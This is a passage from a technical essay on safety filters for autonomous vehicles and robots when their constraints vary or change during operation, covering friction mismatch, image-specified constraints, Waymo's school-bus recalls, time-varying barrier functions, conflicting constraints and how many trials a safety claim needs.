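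The certificate was trained on 27 racing circuits and tested on 11 new ones. With the correct friction value of 0.92, the car stayed on the track in every run. It averaged 13.07 metres per second, compared with 13.16 for certificates trained on each test track. The car also stayed on the new tracks at five other friction levels, again with the correct value.

They then gave the filter wrong friction values, testing 81 combinations of true and assumed friction with 30 simulated runs each. The table gives some of the results.

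| True grip | Assumed grip | Runs that left the track |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.92 | 0.62 or 1.22 | About 90% |
| 0.72 | 0.72 | 0% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |

At a true grip of 0.92, overestimating and underestimating the grip were about equally dangerous, since the difference between 40% and 43% is a single run. On the more slippery surface, overestimating was much worse. A filter that assumes too much grip intervenes less because it relies on cornering force that the tyres cannot provide.

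Errors of up to about 0.10 in the grip estimate caused no violations, which gives the engineer a target. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, they exceed 0.10 about 4.6% of the time. Reducing that to one time in 1,000 would take a standard deviation of about 0.03. However, 30 runs without a violation establish with 95% confidence only that the violation rate is below about 10%.

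The study does not show that a car can estimate its grip this accurately. Sahin and colleagues set the friction value themselves, and the car located the track edges using a stored map and precise satellite positioning. A delivery van on a wet street would have neither advantage. Estimating grip is especially hard in gentle driving, because the tyres use so little of the available grip that sensors can hardly measure how much is left.

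### The full-scale car tests

The real car was an electric passenger car on a closed, dry test area. The professional driver was told to drive it out of the marked corridor. The filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time, and near the edge it often steered in the opposite direction. The car reached 20.8 metres per second (about 47 mph), and its centre of gravity stayed within the corridor in every session.

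Sahin and colleagues repeated the test with assumed friction values of 0.80, 0.85, 0.92 and 1.00, on a surface they had measured at 0.92. The car stayed in the corridor each time, as the simulation predicts for that range. The first simulated failures came at assumed values of 0.72 and 1.12, which they did not try on the car.

The racing controller drove ten laps of an oval course with each of three certificates. The first was trained on the course, the second was trained without data from it, and the third was trained without such data and then given some collected there. Average lap times ranged from 17.85 to 18.43 seconds, with the second certificate averaging 18.08. Using a certificate on a new course therefore reduced speed little, if at all.

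The measurements also showed that the model behind the certificate was wrong in places. In one direction, the largest acceleration it predicted differed from the measured one by up to 3.22 metres per second squared, more than a third of the acceleration that a friction coefficient of 0.92 allows. The model predicted too much acceleration over much of the car's range and too little near the limit of grip, so no single friction value could correct both errors. The car stayed in the corridor anyway, which means a successful test does not show that the certificate's assumptions were true.

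Sahin and colleagues treat their certificate as unproved and list several limits. The constraint covers only the car's centre of gravity, so a car 2 metres wide could satisfy it with its wheels nearly a metre over the line. The specification does not cover rollover, tyre wear or overheating. The hardware tests covered two course shapes and no slippery surfaces. Even in simulation, the lowest friction value was 0.4, which excludes ice.

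### Assuming the strictest condition

If grip is hard to estimate, a developer might always assume the worst case. This is safe for a van braking in a straight line, because a certificate for a slippery road also holds on a dry one.

The argument depends on the cautious action also being safe in the real conditions. This holds for braking but not always for steering. A steering angle that turns a car gently on a slippery road can turn it sharply on a dry one, so a filter that assumes too little grip may steer the car off the inside of a bend. Sahin and colleagues attribute the failures at low assumed grip to the filter's overcautious commands, but they do not establish exactly how those commands took the car off the track. When the true grip was 0.92 and the filter assumed 0.62, about 90% of runs failed.

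In another comparison that supports the same conclusion, they trained a certificate only for a friction coefficient of 0.92, then used it on surfaces with more grip, where its assumption was too pessimistic. On the unseen tracks, 43% of runs left the track at a true friction coefficient of 1.2, and 53% did at both 1.6 and 2.0.

The filtered car averaged 13.1 metres per second when the true grip was 0.92 and 5.3 when it was 0.4. Even if a filter that always assumed 0.4 were safe, it would probably also be slow, keeping the car near the lower speed everywhere.

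A narrower form of caution did better. The filter can take the certificate's lowest value over a band from 10% below the estimated friction coefficient to 10% above it, instead of using the value at one coefficient. For an estimate of 0.92, the band runs from about 0.83 to 1.01. The next table gives average speeds on the unseen tracks, in metres per second. Neither filter had any violations.

| True grip | Single estimate | Lowest value over the band |
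|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.32 | 5.15 |
| 0.6 | 8.93 | 8.21 |
| 0.92 | 13.07 | 12.66 |
| 1.2 | 14.96 | 14.87 |
| 1.6 | 16.84 | 16.75 |
| 2.0 | 18.91 | 18.61 |

The band reduced speed by 8% at a grip of 0.6 and by about 3% or less elsewhere. The estimate at the centre of the band was exactly right in all these runs, and the filter with the single estimate was just as safe. The results therefore show how much the band reduces speed, but not how much protection it gives when the estimate is wrong. To measure that, a developer would have to repeat the mismatch tests with the band in place.

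Assuming that the strictest rule applies has similar problems. A van whose policy applied a 20 mph limit everywhere would never break a speed limit, but it would endanger the traffic behind it on a motorway. When two rules require opposite actions, such as stopping and moving out of the way, neither rule is stricter than the other.

### Showing a robot what to avoid

A person can sometimes supply a constraint that no sensor could measure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety filter that takes an image of an outcome to avoid, such as objects lying in a certain part of a table, and tries to keep the robot from producing it. The user can change the constraint without retraining by supplying a different image.

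The method relies on a world model, a neural network that condenses each camera image into a list of numbers $z$ and predicts how the list will change after each action. The constraint image becomes a list $z_c$ in the same way. A second network, called the projector, extracts the features that matter for safety, so that two images count as similar when their objects are in similar places. The similarity is a number between −1 and 1, and the margin is its negative:

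$$\tilde{\ell}(z;z_c)=-\mathrm{sim}(z,z_c)$$

A situation counts as a failure when this margin is at or below a threshold $\delta$. To set the threshold, Agrawal and colleagues use conformal prediction. They collect $N$ pairs of images that the user would regard as showing the same failure and compute the margin for each pair. They then sort the margins and take the one at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(N+1)\rceil$, counting from the smallest. For a new pair of the same kind ($y=1$), this gives

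$$\mathbb{P}\big(\tilde{\ell}(z;z_c)\le\delta\;\big|\;y=1\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

With 99 pairs and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold is the 90th smallest margin. If that margin is −0.7, the filter treats any image with a similarity of at least 0.7 as a failure, and on average it will recognise at least 90% of new failures. For some constraint images, the rate may be much lower. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the filter more cautious, because it also counts images with lower similarity as failures.

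Recognising a failure is not enough to prevent one, because the robot may already have swept the objects into the forbidden area. The filter therefore uses a learned reachability value function $V$, which estimates the lowest margin still to come under the safest actions. A learned safety policy takes over when

$$V(z';z_c)\le\delta$$

where $z'$ is the predicted result of the proposed action. The conformal guarantee covers the similarity measure $\tilde{\ell}$, whereas this decision depends on $V$. Suppose the threshold is −0.7, and an action would lead to a state whose true value is −0.75, which means that a failure has become unavoidable. If the network estimates the value at −0.65, the filter allows the action, although the threshold is correctly calibrated.

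Agrawal and colleagues prove that the same threshold is right for both margins and values if the value function $V$ is exact. Subtracting $\delta$ from every margin then subtracts $\delta$ from every value, so a user can change the threshold without retraining the filter. For a learned value function, they state that they apply the threshold "assuming that approximation errors are marginal". Calibrating $V$ directly would require knowing from which states failure is unavoidable, and developers rarely know this for a task learned from camera images.

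Their simulation gives an idea of how large the errors can be. A car moving at constant speed had to stay at least 0.5 metres from a position shown in an image. They set $\alpha$ to 0.005, so the similarity measure should recognise at least 99.5% of failures. They ran the safety policy by itself from 250 starting states where a violation was avoidable. It stayed safe in 92.4% of runs, and the other 19 ended in a violation. A policy given exact positions instead of images stayed safe in 98.8%. A policy trained from images for one fixed constraint stayed safe in 90.8%, so the ability to change constraints does not seem to have caused the extra failures.

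In the hardware test, a Franka arm swept small objects across a table with a brush. A person controlled the arm remotely and the filter corrected the commands, so this test also had no reinforcement learning policy to supervise. Agrawal and colleagues recorded 30 movements that swept objects towards a forbidden region, each with a different constraint image, and replayed them with the filter on. The objects were within the threshold distance of the forbidden region less than 2% of the time. The filter also succeeded more often than a set of three fixed filters, each trained for one region. When an image showed a region between two of these regions, none of the fixed filters detected the danger, but the adaptive one did.

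The filter relies on the constraint image resembling images from the world model's training. It also represents every image by the features its projector has learned, which for the arm were the positions of objects. If a user supplied a picture of a full cup to mean "do not spill this", the filter would instead keep objects away from the cup's position. Without the projector, the simulated filter's safe rate fell to 83.6%, so the developer has to decide in advance what kind of instruction users will want to give.

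People on the road give instructions by gesture, which a vehicle has to recognise before it can obey. In November 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. The reasons included a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

### Recognising a stopped school bus

Some rules apply only while a particular situation lasts. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and remain stopped. Deciding whether the rule applies is harder than obeying it, because a stopped vehicle only has to stay where it is.

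In September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a school bus that was letting children off. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and past its extended stop arm. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October and judged in its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), that earlier similar incidents were likely. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations.

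Waymo filed a recall that December covering the software in 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the problem to an August release that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software included features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, the software could wrongly classify a car that had stopped or was stopping for a bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would move off while the bus's signals were still active.

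In these cases, the car had begun to respond correctly to the bus, but a second rule, about not blocking other vehicles, overrode that response because of a mistaken prediction. The recall report describes the fault as one of priorities between software features, and gives no reason to think that a constraint-adaptive learned policy caused it. But if such a policy received its constraint from software like this, it could follow its input perfectly and still pass the bus.

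The features that caused the conflict had existed before August without this effect. Changing the prediction method was enough to alter when the car obeyed the school-bus rule, so developers who change one part of such a system have to retest how it recognises rules they did not mean to affect.

By 17 November 2025, Waymo had corrected all the affected vehicles so that staying stopped for a bus took priority over getting out of the way. The recall report lists 12 traffic citations for the fault and no collisions.

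On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, for what appears to be a different reason. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

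Adding a person therefore introduced another way to get the context wrong. The question also demanded a definite answer, although the two possible mistakes have very different consequences. Let $p$ be the probability that the signals are active, $D$ the harm of waiting unnecessarily, and $H$ the harm of passing a bus that is loading children. Moving off is reasonable only if

$$pH<(1-p)D,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p<\frac{D}{D+H}$$

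If passing the bus is 1,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary wait, the car should move only when the probability of active signals is below about 0.1%. A single "No" from someone watching a video feed may not justify that much confidence, especially when the car's software has already stopped for the bus. Assuming the strictest condition works better here than it did for grip, because staying put is nearly always safe. The exception is a car blocking an ambulance, the kind of case Waymo's other rule was meant to handle.

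In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the 2025 correction had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency found most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the correction was complete. NHTSA will investigate the causes of these later incidents in an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles. It has not found that the correction failed, and some of the later incidents may have had other causes, as the one in January seems to have had. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has improved its vehicles' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March.

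The number of incidents does not show how reliably the cars recognise the rule, because the number also depends on how many stopped buses they meet. If a fleet met 1,000 stopped buses a day, a system that was right 99.9% of the time would still pass about one a day. NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked how the software detects and classifies such buses, what criteria the software or a remote assistant uses to let the car proceed, and whether the approach varies by location. A developer making a safety claim about any context-dependent rule would need to answer much the same questions.

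When a machine cannot recognise a situation reliably, its operator can keep it away from places where the situation occurs. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) notes that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo issued another recall in 2026 after its software had allowed cars to enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. According to NHTSA, the company restricted freeway driving while it developed a correction. Such a restriction narrows the operational design domain, and it works only if the operator knows where and when the situation is likely to arise. School timetables and freeway maps provide this information in these two cases, but an operator cannot predict where and when a police officer will give hand signals.

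## When the constraint changes during operation

A van can identify every speed limit correctly, obey each one once it has adjusted its speed, and still speed every time the limit falls. Suppose the limit drops from 50 km/h to 30 km/h. A van travelling at 50 km/h obeys the first limit but is 20 km/h over the second as it passes the sign. No action at that point can prevent this, because the van needs time to slow down.

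The proofs for the two limits don't cover the change from one to the other. Each assumes that the van starts inside the safe set for its limit, and a van travelling at 50 km/h is outside the safe set for 30 km/h. A safe transition also requires the machine to be in the new safe set by the time the new constraint takes effect.

### How much notice a machine needs

Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h means going from 13.9 to 8.3 metres per second. At a gentle deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, this takes about 31 metres. If the software needs half a second to read the sign and start braking, the van covers another 7 metres at full speed, which makes 38 metres in all. With a delay of $\tau$ and a deceleration of $b$, the distance is

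$$d=v_1\tau+\frac{v_1^2-v_2^2}{2b}$$

The delay matters more when the van brakes harder. At 6 metres per second squared, braking takes only 10 metres, and the half-second delay adds two thirds to that.

Some changes arrive at a time instead of a place, as when an operator lowers the limit by radio. The van then needs $\tau+(v_1-v_2)/b$, or about 3.3 seconds. For any machine, let $T(s)$ be the shortest time in which it can get from state $s$ into the new safe set without breaking the old constraint on the way. The notice $N$ must satisfy

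$$N\;\ge\;\tau+\max_{s\in\mathcal{S}_{\text{old}}}T(s)$$

The maximum covers every state in the old safe set, because the constraint may change while the system is in any of them. Sometimes no amount of notice is enough. For example, a drone that must first stay above 50 metres and then below 40 has to cross the band between 40 and 50 metres, which both rules forbid.

Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, apply this kind of condition to a simulated warehouse, where the required distances depend on what each robot is and what it carries. They prove that the robots stay safe through any finite number of changes if each new constraint starts with some margin and the robots' actions satisfy every active barrier condition. Sensors provide the notice for people and other robots. A constraint takes effect when a robot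 comes within 7 metres of a person or another robot, and the most demanding pair needs 6.34 metres at normal speeds.

There is no such notice when a robot picks up a hazardous load. The robot must immediately keep the load 2 metres from people, so the software postpones the pickup until the robot has enough margin. Without this check, the share of runs with a violation rose from 22% to 74% for the standard team. With unfamiliar combinations of robot and load, it rose from 40% to 96%, and 217 pickups in 100 runs began with somebody already too close. A conventional controller with a safety filter drove the robots in these runs.

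### When the notice is too short

Suppose a parked lorry hides the 30 km/h sign until the van is 25 metres away. After the half-second delay, 18 metres are left, and with gentle braking the van would pass the sign at about 40 km/h. It can still comply by braking at 3.4 metres per second squared, which a dry road easily allows. If the sign appears only 12 metres ahead, the van would pass it at 41 km/h even when braking at 6 metres per second squared. The developer has to decide in advance what the van should do when it can't slow down in time.

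One option when a limit tightens is a grace period, during which the machine may exceed the new limit while it slows down. Human drivers already get one on English motorways with variable speed limits. According to Highways England's *Variable speed limits*, the police ensure a minimum delay after the displayed limit changes before enforcing the new one.

The arrangement depends on accurate timing. A UK government statement to Parliament describes a slight lag between signs and cameras that left some drivers without enough time to respond. National Highways' *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) reports about 2,650 wrong camera activations since 2021. A van could have a similar fault if its policy and safety filter received a new limit at different times.

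*Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking* (Chen, Cassandras and colleagues, 2026) turns a grace period into a barrier condition. The designer chooses a curve that rises from the current violation to zero at a set time, and the controller makes the barrier function follow it. The van's violation is 5.6 metres per second. A straight line to zero over 4 seconds requires a deceleration of 1.4 metres per second squared. Over 1 second it requires 5.6, and over half a second 11, which is more than the van's brakes can deliver. Chen and colleagues tested the method with an optimisation-based controller on simulated connected vehicles in a roundabout, where vehicles often broke the constraint for the next merging point as soon as they left the previous one.

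*Timed Recovery Safe Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming* (2026) uses a related rule for optimisation algorithms. The longer the algorithm stays outside the limit, the smaller the violation it is permitted, so it has to return within the limit before the allowed time ends.

A grace period suits a legal limit, because an authority can grant one, but not a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, because the danger starts at once. In that case, the machine needs to hand over to a backup controller or take the least-bad action, usually the one that keeps the violation as small and brief as possible. A safety case should state which of these three responses applies to each constraint, how long any grace period lasts, and how large a violation the developer accepts. A van with five speed limits has ten possible downward changes, and the test team has to try each one with the shortest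 notice and the poorest grip that the developer claims to cover.

### Barrier conditions for a moving constraint

A barrier function can include the changing limit directly. If the limit at time $t$ is $v_{\lim}(t)$, the van's margin is

$$\Phi(t,s)=v_{\lim}(t)-v$$

When the margin is zero, the van must be able to stop it from falling further. Its strongest braking reduces $v$ at the rate $b$, so the limit may not fall faster than that:

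$$\frac{d v_{\lim}}{dt}\;\ge\;-b$$

A sign that lowers the limit from 50 to 30 km/h breaks this condition because the limit drops instantly. The software can meet the condition by gradually lowering the limit it gives the policy to 30 before the van reaches the sign. At 2 metres per second squared, this takes 2.8 seconds, so the van needs the same notice as before.

Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2025) prove a general version in *On Uniformly Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions*. They add a term that depends only on time to a barrier function $\Phi(s)$ for a fixed constraint, giving $\Phi(s)+\lambda(t)$. The sum remains a valid barrier function if $\lambda$ falls no faster than the machine can move towards safety. The fall must also slow down as $\lambda$ approaches zero, so the limit has to level off at its final value. The theorem allows sudden jumps only when they enlarge the safe set. It therefore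 covers a limit that rises from 30 to 50 in one step, but not one that falls abruptly.

This works only for barrier functions that stay valid when shifted, and most ways of constructing one do not ensure that. In *Predictive Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions and its Application to Time-Varying Constraints* (2025), Wiltz and Dimarogonas give a method that ensures it for shifts up to a size the designer chooses in advance. The designer does not have to compute a new function when the constraint changes within that range. They demonstrate the method in simulation, and it needs no learned policy.

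*STL-GCS* (2026) requires a planner for tasks with deadlines to ensure that any position allowed just before a switch is still allowed just after it. The planner does this by shrinking the permitted region beforehand. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) gives a small example with a learned policy, in which a simulated cart and pole reached a target without violations while two moving objects restricted the cart's position. The limits moved with the objects, however, rather than changing abruptly as a speed limit does.

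### When the machine's dynamics change

The safe set can also shrink while the limit stays the same, for example when the road turns wet or the load shifts. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a safety filter for such changes. The filter keeps a bank of candidate models, each with different values for quantities such as wind and payload. At every step, it ranks the models by how well they predicted the last few movements. It then allows only actions that satisfy the barrier condition under every model whose error is within a set tolerance of the lowest. A wider tolerance keeps more models and makes the filter more cautious.

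Their proof that the machine stays safe needs four things. The bank must contain a model at least as pessimistic about safety as the truth, the tolerance must be wide enough to keep that model, and some action must satisfy all the conditions. The remaining requirement, regime-change compatibility, concerns the moment of change. If $\theta_k$ describes the physical conditions at step $k$, and $\psi$ is an intermediate barrier function, then

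$$\psi(s_{k+1};\theta_k)\ge 0\;\Rightarrow\;\psi(s_{k+1};\theta_{k+1})\ge 0$$

For the van, $\psi$ corresponds to the distance to the line minus the braking distance. If the van runs onto a wet patch that halves its braking force, $\psi$ can immediately become negative, meaning the van can no longer stop in time even though it is no closer to the line. The proof assumes that such changes do not happen, so it does not show that the filter could handle one. An engineer who expects wet patches would have to make the van satisfy the wet-road condition before it reaches them.

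AL-Sunni and colleagues compared filters on a simulated quadrotor that flew through five gates with a payload of unknown mass, while the wind abruptly reversed three times. With the LBA-CBF filter, the quadrotor reached the goal safely from all 26 starting positions. Three filters that adapt by continuously updating an estimate succeeded in 88%, 62% and 62% of runs. Those three did not explicitly identify how the payload changed the effect of the rotors, so the gap may partly reflect LBA-CBF's better model rather than faster adaptation. With only 26 runs, LBA-CBF's true failure rate could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

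Each collision came after the filter found no action near an obstacle that met its conditions, and the software fell back on the unfiltered command. That command came from a conventional controller that headed straight for the goal and did not account for obstacles.

On a physical Crazyflie drone, again with a conventional controller, the filter kept the drone clear of an obstacle in eight flights past a fan. The same filter with a fixed model let the drone cross the boundary in six of eight. In another test, AL-Sunni and colleagues cut a swinging payload loose in flight, but the fixed-model filter had already failed with the payload attached, so the two filters could not be compared after the release. A small racing car completed six laps on slippery plastic tyres and five on rubber ones. The fixed model had been fitted to rubber tyres, so it was wrong for the plastic ones from the start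 of the run, and the test did not cover a sudden loss of grip.

### Whether the learner can adapt in time

LILAC+, the safety layer that Tomashevskiy proposed in May 2026 for policies that keep learning, asks whether the agent can adapt as fast as its surroundings are about to change. It forecasts the context $H$ steps ahead and calculates

$$\rho=\frac{v^{\text{req}}}{v^{\text{cap}}+\epsilon},\qquad v^{\text{req}}=\frac{\text{forecast change in context}}{H}$$

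Here $v^{\text{cap}}$ is how fast the agent can adapt, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. When $\rho$ exceeds 1, the layer tightens its limits on following distance, time to collision and similar quantities.

The estimate of $v^{\text{cap}}$ is the largest recent change in context after which the vehicle returned to permitted actions without using the fallback, or a cautious default if there has been none. As described, this is the size of a change, while $v^{\text{req}}$ is a change per step, so a developer would need to settle the units before relying on the ratio. For example, if a measure of traffic density is due to rise by 0.6 over 10 steps, $v^{\text{req}}$ is 0.06 per step. If the agent has previously coped with a rise of 0.3 over 10 steps, dividing 0.06 by the size of that rise gives a reassuring 0.2, but dividing it by its rate, 0.03 per step, gives 2.

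The tests used a simulated motorway merge with changing traffic density, driver aggressiveness and sensor noise. The table gives averages over 30 runs under the strongest changes. Violations are counted per time step.

| Controller | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy without constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints account for most of the improvement. Adapting them removed about two thirds of the remaining violations and lowered the reward by 8%. However, the layer read the context from the simulator, so the experiment did not test whether a vehicle could infer the context from its sensors. The forecasts came from counts of past transitions, and Tomashevskiy warns that they may fail when changes are abrupt or unfamiliar.

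The ratio also leaves out braking distance. A van may have a $\rho$ well below 1 and still be too close to a sign to slow down in time, so a developer needs both calculations. A later paper, *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), forecasts further ahead and reports fewer collisions, but it holds the context constant within each episode, so it does not test a change during a drive.

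### Constraints that alternate rapidly

A camera might read a dirty sign as 30 in one frame and 50 in the next. A van that followed every reading would keep braking and accelerating, and could be well above 30 whenever the reading returned to 30. To be safe whichever value comes next, the van has to stay in both safe sets. It can do this by driving no faster than 30, but the drone with the two height rules has no state that satisfies both.

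A common remedy is a minimum dwell time between switches. For a speed limit, the van can start slowing as soon as it reads a lower value, but speed up only after a higher value has held for, say, 3 seconds. This delay puts the van about 17 metres behind each time the limit actually rises from 30 to 50 km/h.

*Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves a minimum time between switches for a filter that changes to another barrier function when the current one permits too few actions. That filter determines when it switches, whereas the van must switch when a road sign requires it. For controllers that switch between targets, *Switching Among Feedback-Linearizing Output Sets (Melds)* (2025) shows that waiting longer between switches reduces the disturbance from each one but cannot make up for incompatible targets.

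Speed limits may also alternate along a road. The van needs 62 metres to speed up from 30 to 50 km/h and slow down again, both at 2 metres per second squared, so it gains little from a short 50 km/h stretch between two 30 km/h zones.

The developer has to specify the shortest interval between constraint changes that the safety claim covers, and which value applies while the reading is uncertain. Tests should change the constraint at that interval and always tighten it at the worst moment, when the van has just reached its highest speed. They should also include faster changes, to check that the software falls back to the stricter value.

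### Constraints that conflict

Two constraints may each be achievable alone but impossible to meet together. Suppose the van is 2 metres wide and the only way through is a 5-metre gap between a pedestrian and an oncoming cyclist. The van needs 5.5 metres to leave 2 metres for the pedestrian and 1.5 for the cyclist. If it detects the problem early enough, it can wait. If the gap narrows to 5 metres when the van is already alongside them, it will be half a metre short whatever it does.

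Wu and colleagues prove that some conflicts are unavoidable when each barrier function covers only one pair of robots. If two robots approach a third from opposite sides, each pair's condition can depend on the middle robot braking fully, but that robot cannot brake in both directions at once. A collision can therefore already be inevitable while all three pairs have a positive margin.

In the warehouse simulations, all 466 violations examined began within a second of a conflict. At its worst, a typical violation intruded on the required distance by 10–17%, or 20–34 centimetres for a 2-metre rule. In more than half the cases, the robot was not moving towards the person or robot it came too close to. The simulated people ignored the robots, so some walked too close to them.

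When no action satisfies every condition, their filter chooses the one that minimises

$$\lVert a-a_{\text{proposed}}\rVert^2+\mu\sum_i(\text{shortfall}_i)^2$$

With a large $\mu$, reducing the shortfalls matters far more than following the proposed action. Every constraint has the same weight, so in the van's case the shortfall would be about 25 centimetres for the pedestrian and 25 for the cyclist. Giving the pedestrian four times the weight would change these to 10 and 40, and giving the pedestrian strict priority would leave the cyclist with all 50. Wu and colleagues list priorities that favour people as future work.

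A learned policy can make conflicts, where no action satisfies every condition, rarer by avoiding the situations that lead to them. One constraint-adaptive policy, trained with reinforcement learning, takes the distance currently required for each pair as an input. It reduced the rate of conflicts by 18–41% compared with the conventional controller behind the same filter. The share of runs with a violation fell from 22% to 12% for the standard team, but only from 70% to 65% with 32 robots. Without the filter, the policy caused a violation in every run.

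For each pair of constraints that can conflict, the developer has to specify which takes priority, and how far and how fast the machine may intrude on the other. Finding the conflicts takes a deliberate search. Wu and colleagues checked 78,837 states from their simulations and found that the robots could satisfy every barrier condition at once in 94.4% of them. A test team could start further runs from states like the remaining 5.6% and measure how close the machine comes to people.

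## Testing across the whole range of constraints

A test team has to look for many problems besides conflicts between constraints, and it has far more cases to check when a policy accepts a range of constraints. Its work consists of verification, which checks a system against its written specification, and validation, which checks whether the system does what people need in the conditions where they will use it. If the specification wrongly lists a 20 mph street as 30, a van that drives there at 29 passes verification but fails validation.

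A constraint-adaptive policy has a behaviour to test at each value of its input, and the budget experiments showed that a good result at one value can reveal little about another. Research benchmarks test only a few of these values. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* follows a standard protocol that tests each policy at three cost budgets, such as 20, 40 and 80, and averages the scores. Suppose a policy incurs costs of 30, 20 and 40 under these budgets, respectively. Its average cost of 30 is below the average budget of about 47, so it looks safe, although it exceeds the strictest budget by half.

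### How many trials a claim needs

If a policy fails each independent trial with probability $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Thirty trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 9.5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure. If the policy fails once, the total rises to about 4,740, and the team has to count that failure instead of starting again.

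Suppose the van accepts four constraint variables: a speed limit, a clearance from pedestrians, a clearance from cyclists, and a limit on how hard it may brake with a fragile load. If each variable has five levels, there are $5^4=625$ combinations. At 2,995 trials per combination, the team needs 1,871,875 trials.

Even then, if the true failure rate were just above 0.1% in every combination, about 31 of the 625 would pass by luck. To keep the chance of even one such false pass to 5%, each combination would need 9,429 trials without a failure, or 5.9 million trials in all.

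Running 1.9 million five-minute trials on a test track would take one van about 18 years of driving day and night. Simulation is much cheaper. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports running 2,000 short episodes of a lorry-driving simulation in 26 hours on a cloud computer that costs $1.20 an hour. At that rate, 1.9 million episodes would cost about $29,500.

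Transitions make exhaustive testing impractical even in simulation. The van could switch from any of the 625 combinations to any of the other 624, so there are 390,000 possible transitions. Testing each to the same standard would take 1.2 billion episodes and cost about $18 million, even without varying the weather or the traffic.

### When results can be pooled

Testers can run fewer trials by counting a success in one combination as evidence about the others. This requires an assumption about how the combinations' failure rates are related, and the claim testers can support depends on which assumption they make.

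The simplest is that the tests contain each combination as often as the van will meet it in service. The trials then measure the overall failure rate

$$\bar p=w_1p_1+w_2p_2+\dots+w_{625}p_{625}$$

where $p_i$ is the failure rate in combination $i$ and $w_i$ is its share of the van's trips. Engineers call these shares the operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build reliability estimates on such a profile, although their method covers classifiers, not control policies.

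With this assumption, 2,995 clean trials in total are enough to show that $\bar p$ is below 0.1%. But, as with the statistical bounds for certificates, a low average failure rate can hide one bad combination. If all combinations are equally common and the van fails 10% of the time in only one, there is a 62% chance that 2,995 random trials will include no failures.

The team could also assume that the failure rate changes slowly as the constraint changes. If the rate is at most 0.1% at a speed limit of 20 mph, and changes by no more than 0.02 percentage points per mph, then it is at most 0.2% at 25 mph. The team has to justify the 0.02 figure, which would be badly wrong near a speed limit at which the policy suddenly switches from waiting to overtaking.

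Engineers also often assume that a system that passes a hard test will pass easier ones, so they test only the worst case. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* on eight openly available autopilots, four built from separate modules and four learned end to end. They tested each autopilot at merges, lane changes and intersections, and varied the distances to an approaching vehicle and to one in front.

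Five of the eight, including all four learned ones, had what Li and colleagues call irrational safety failures, which made up between 1.7% and 7.3% of tests in the scenarios where they occurred. The tests varied the traffic but not the rules, so they are only indirect evidence about constraint-adaptive policies. It may also be unclear which constraint is harder for such a policy. A 20 mph limit is harder to meet than a 30 mph one for a van that arrives at speed, but at 30 mph the van needs more than twice the distance to stop for a pedestrian that it needs at 20 mph.

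All these calculations also assume independent trials, and repeated encounters with the same situation are not independent. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones, describes five cars driving past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix on 19 April and seven entering closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. If a hundred cars pass the same row of cones, the team learns a lot about those cones but much less about construction zones in general. The same is true of a simulator that runs one street a thousand times with slightly different traffic.

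### Choosing the tests

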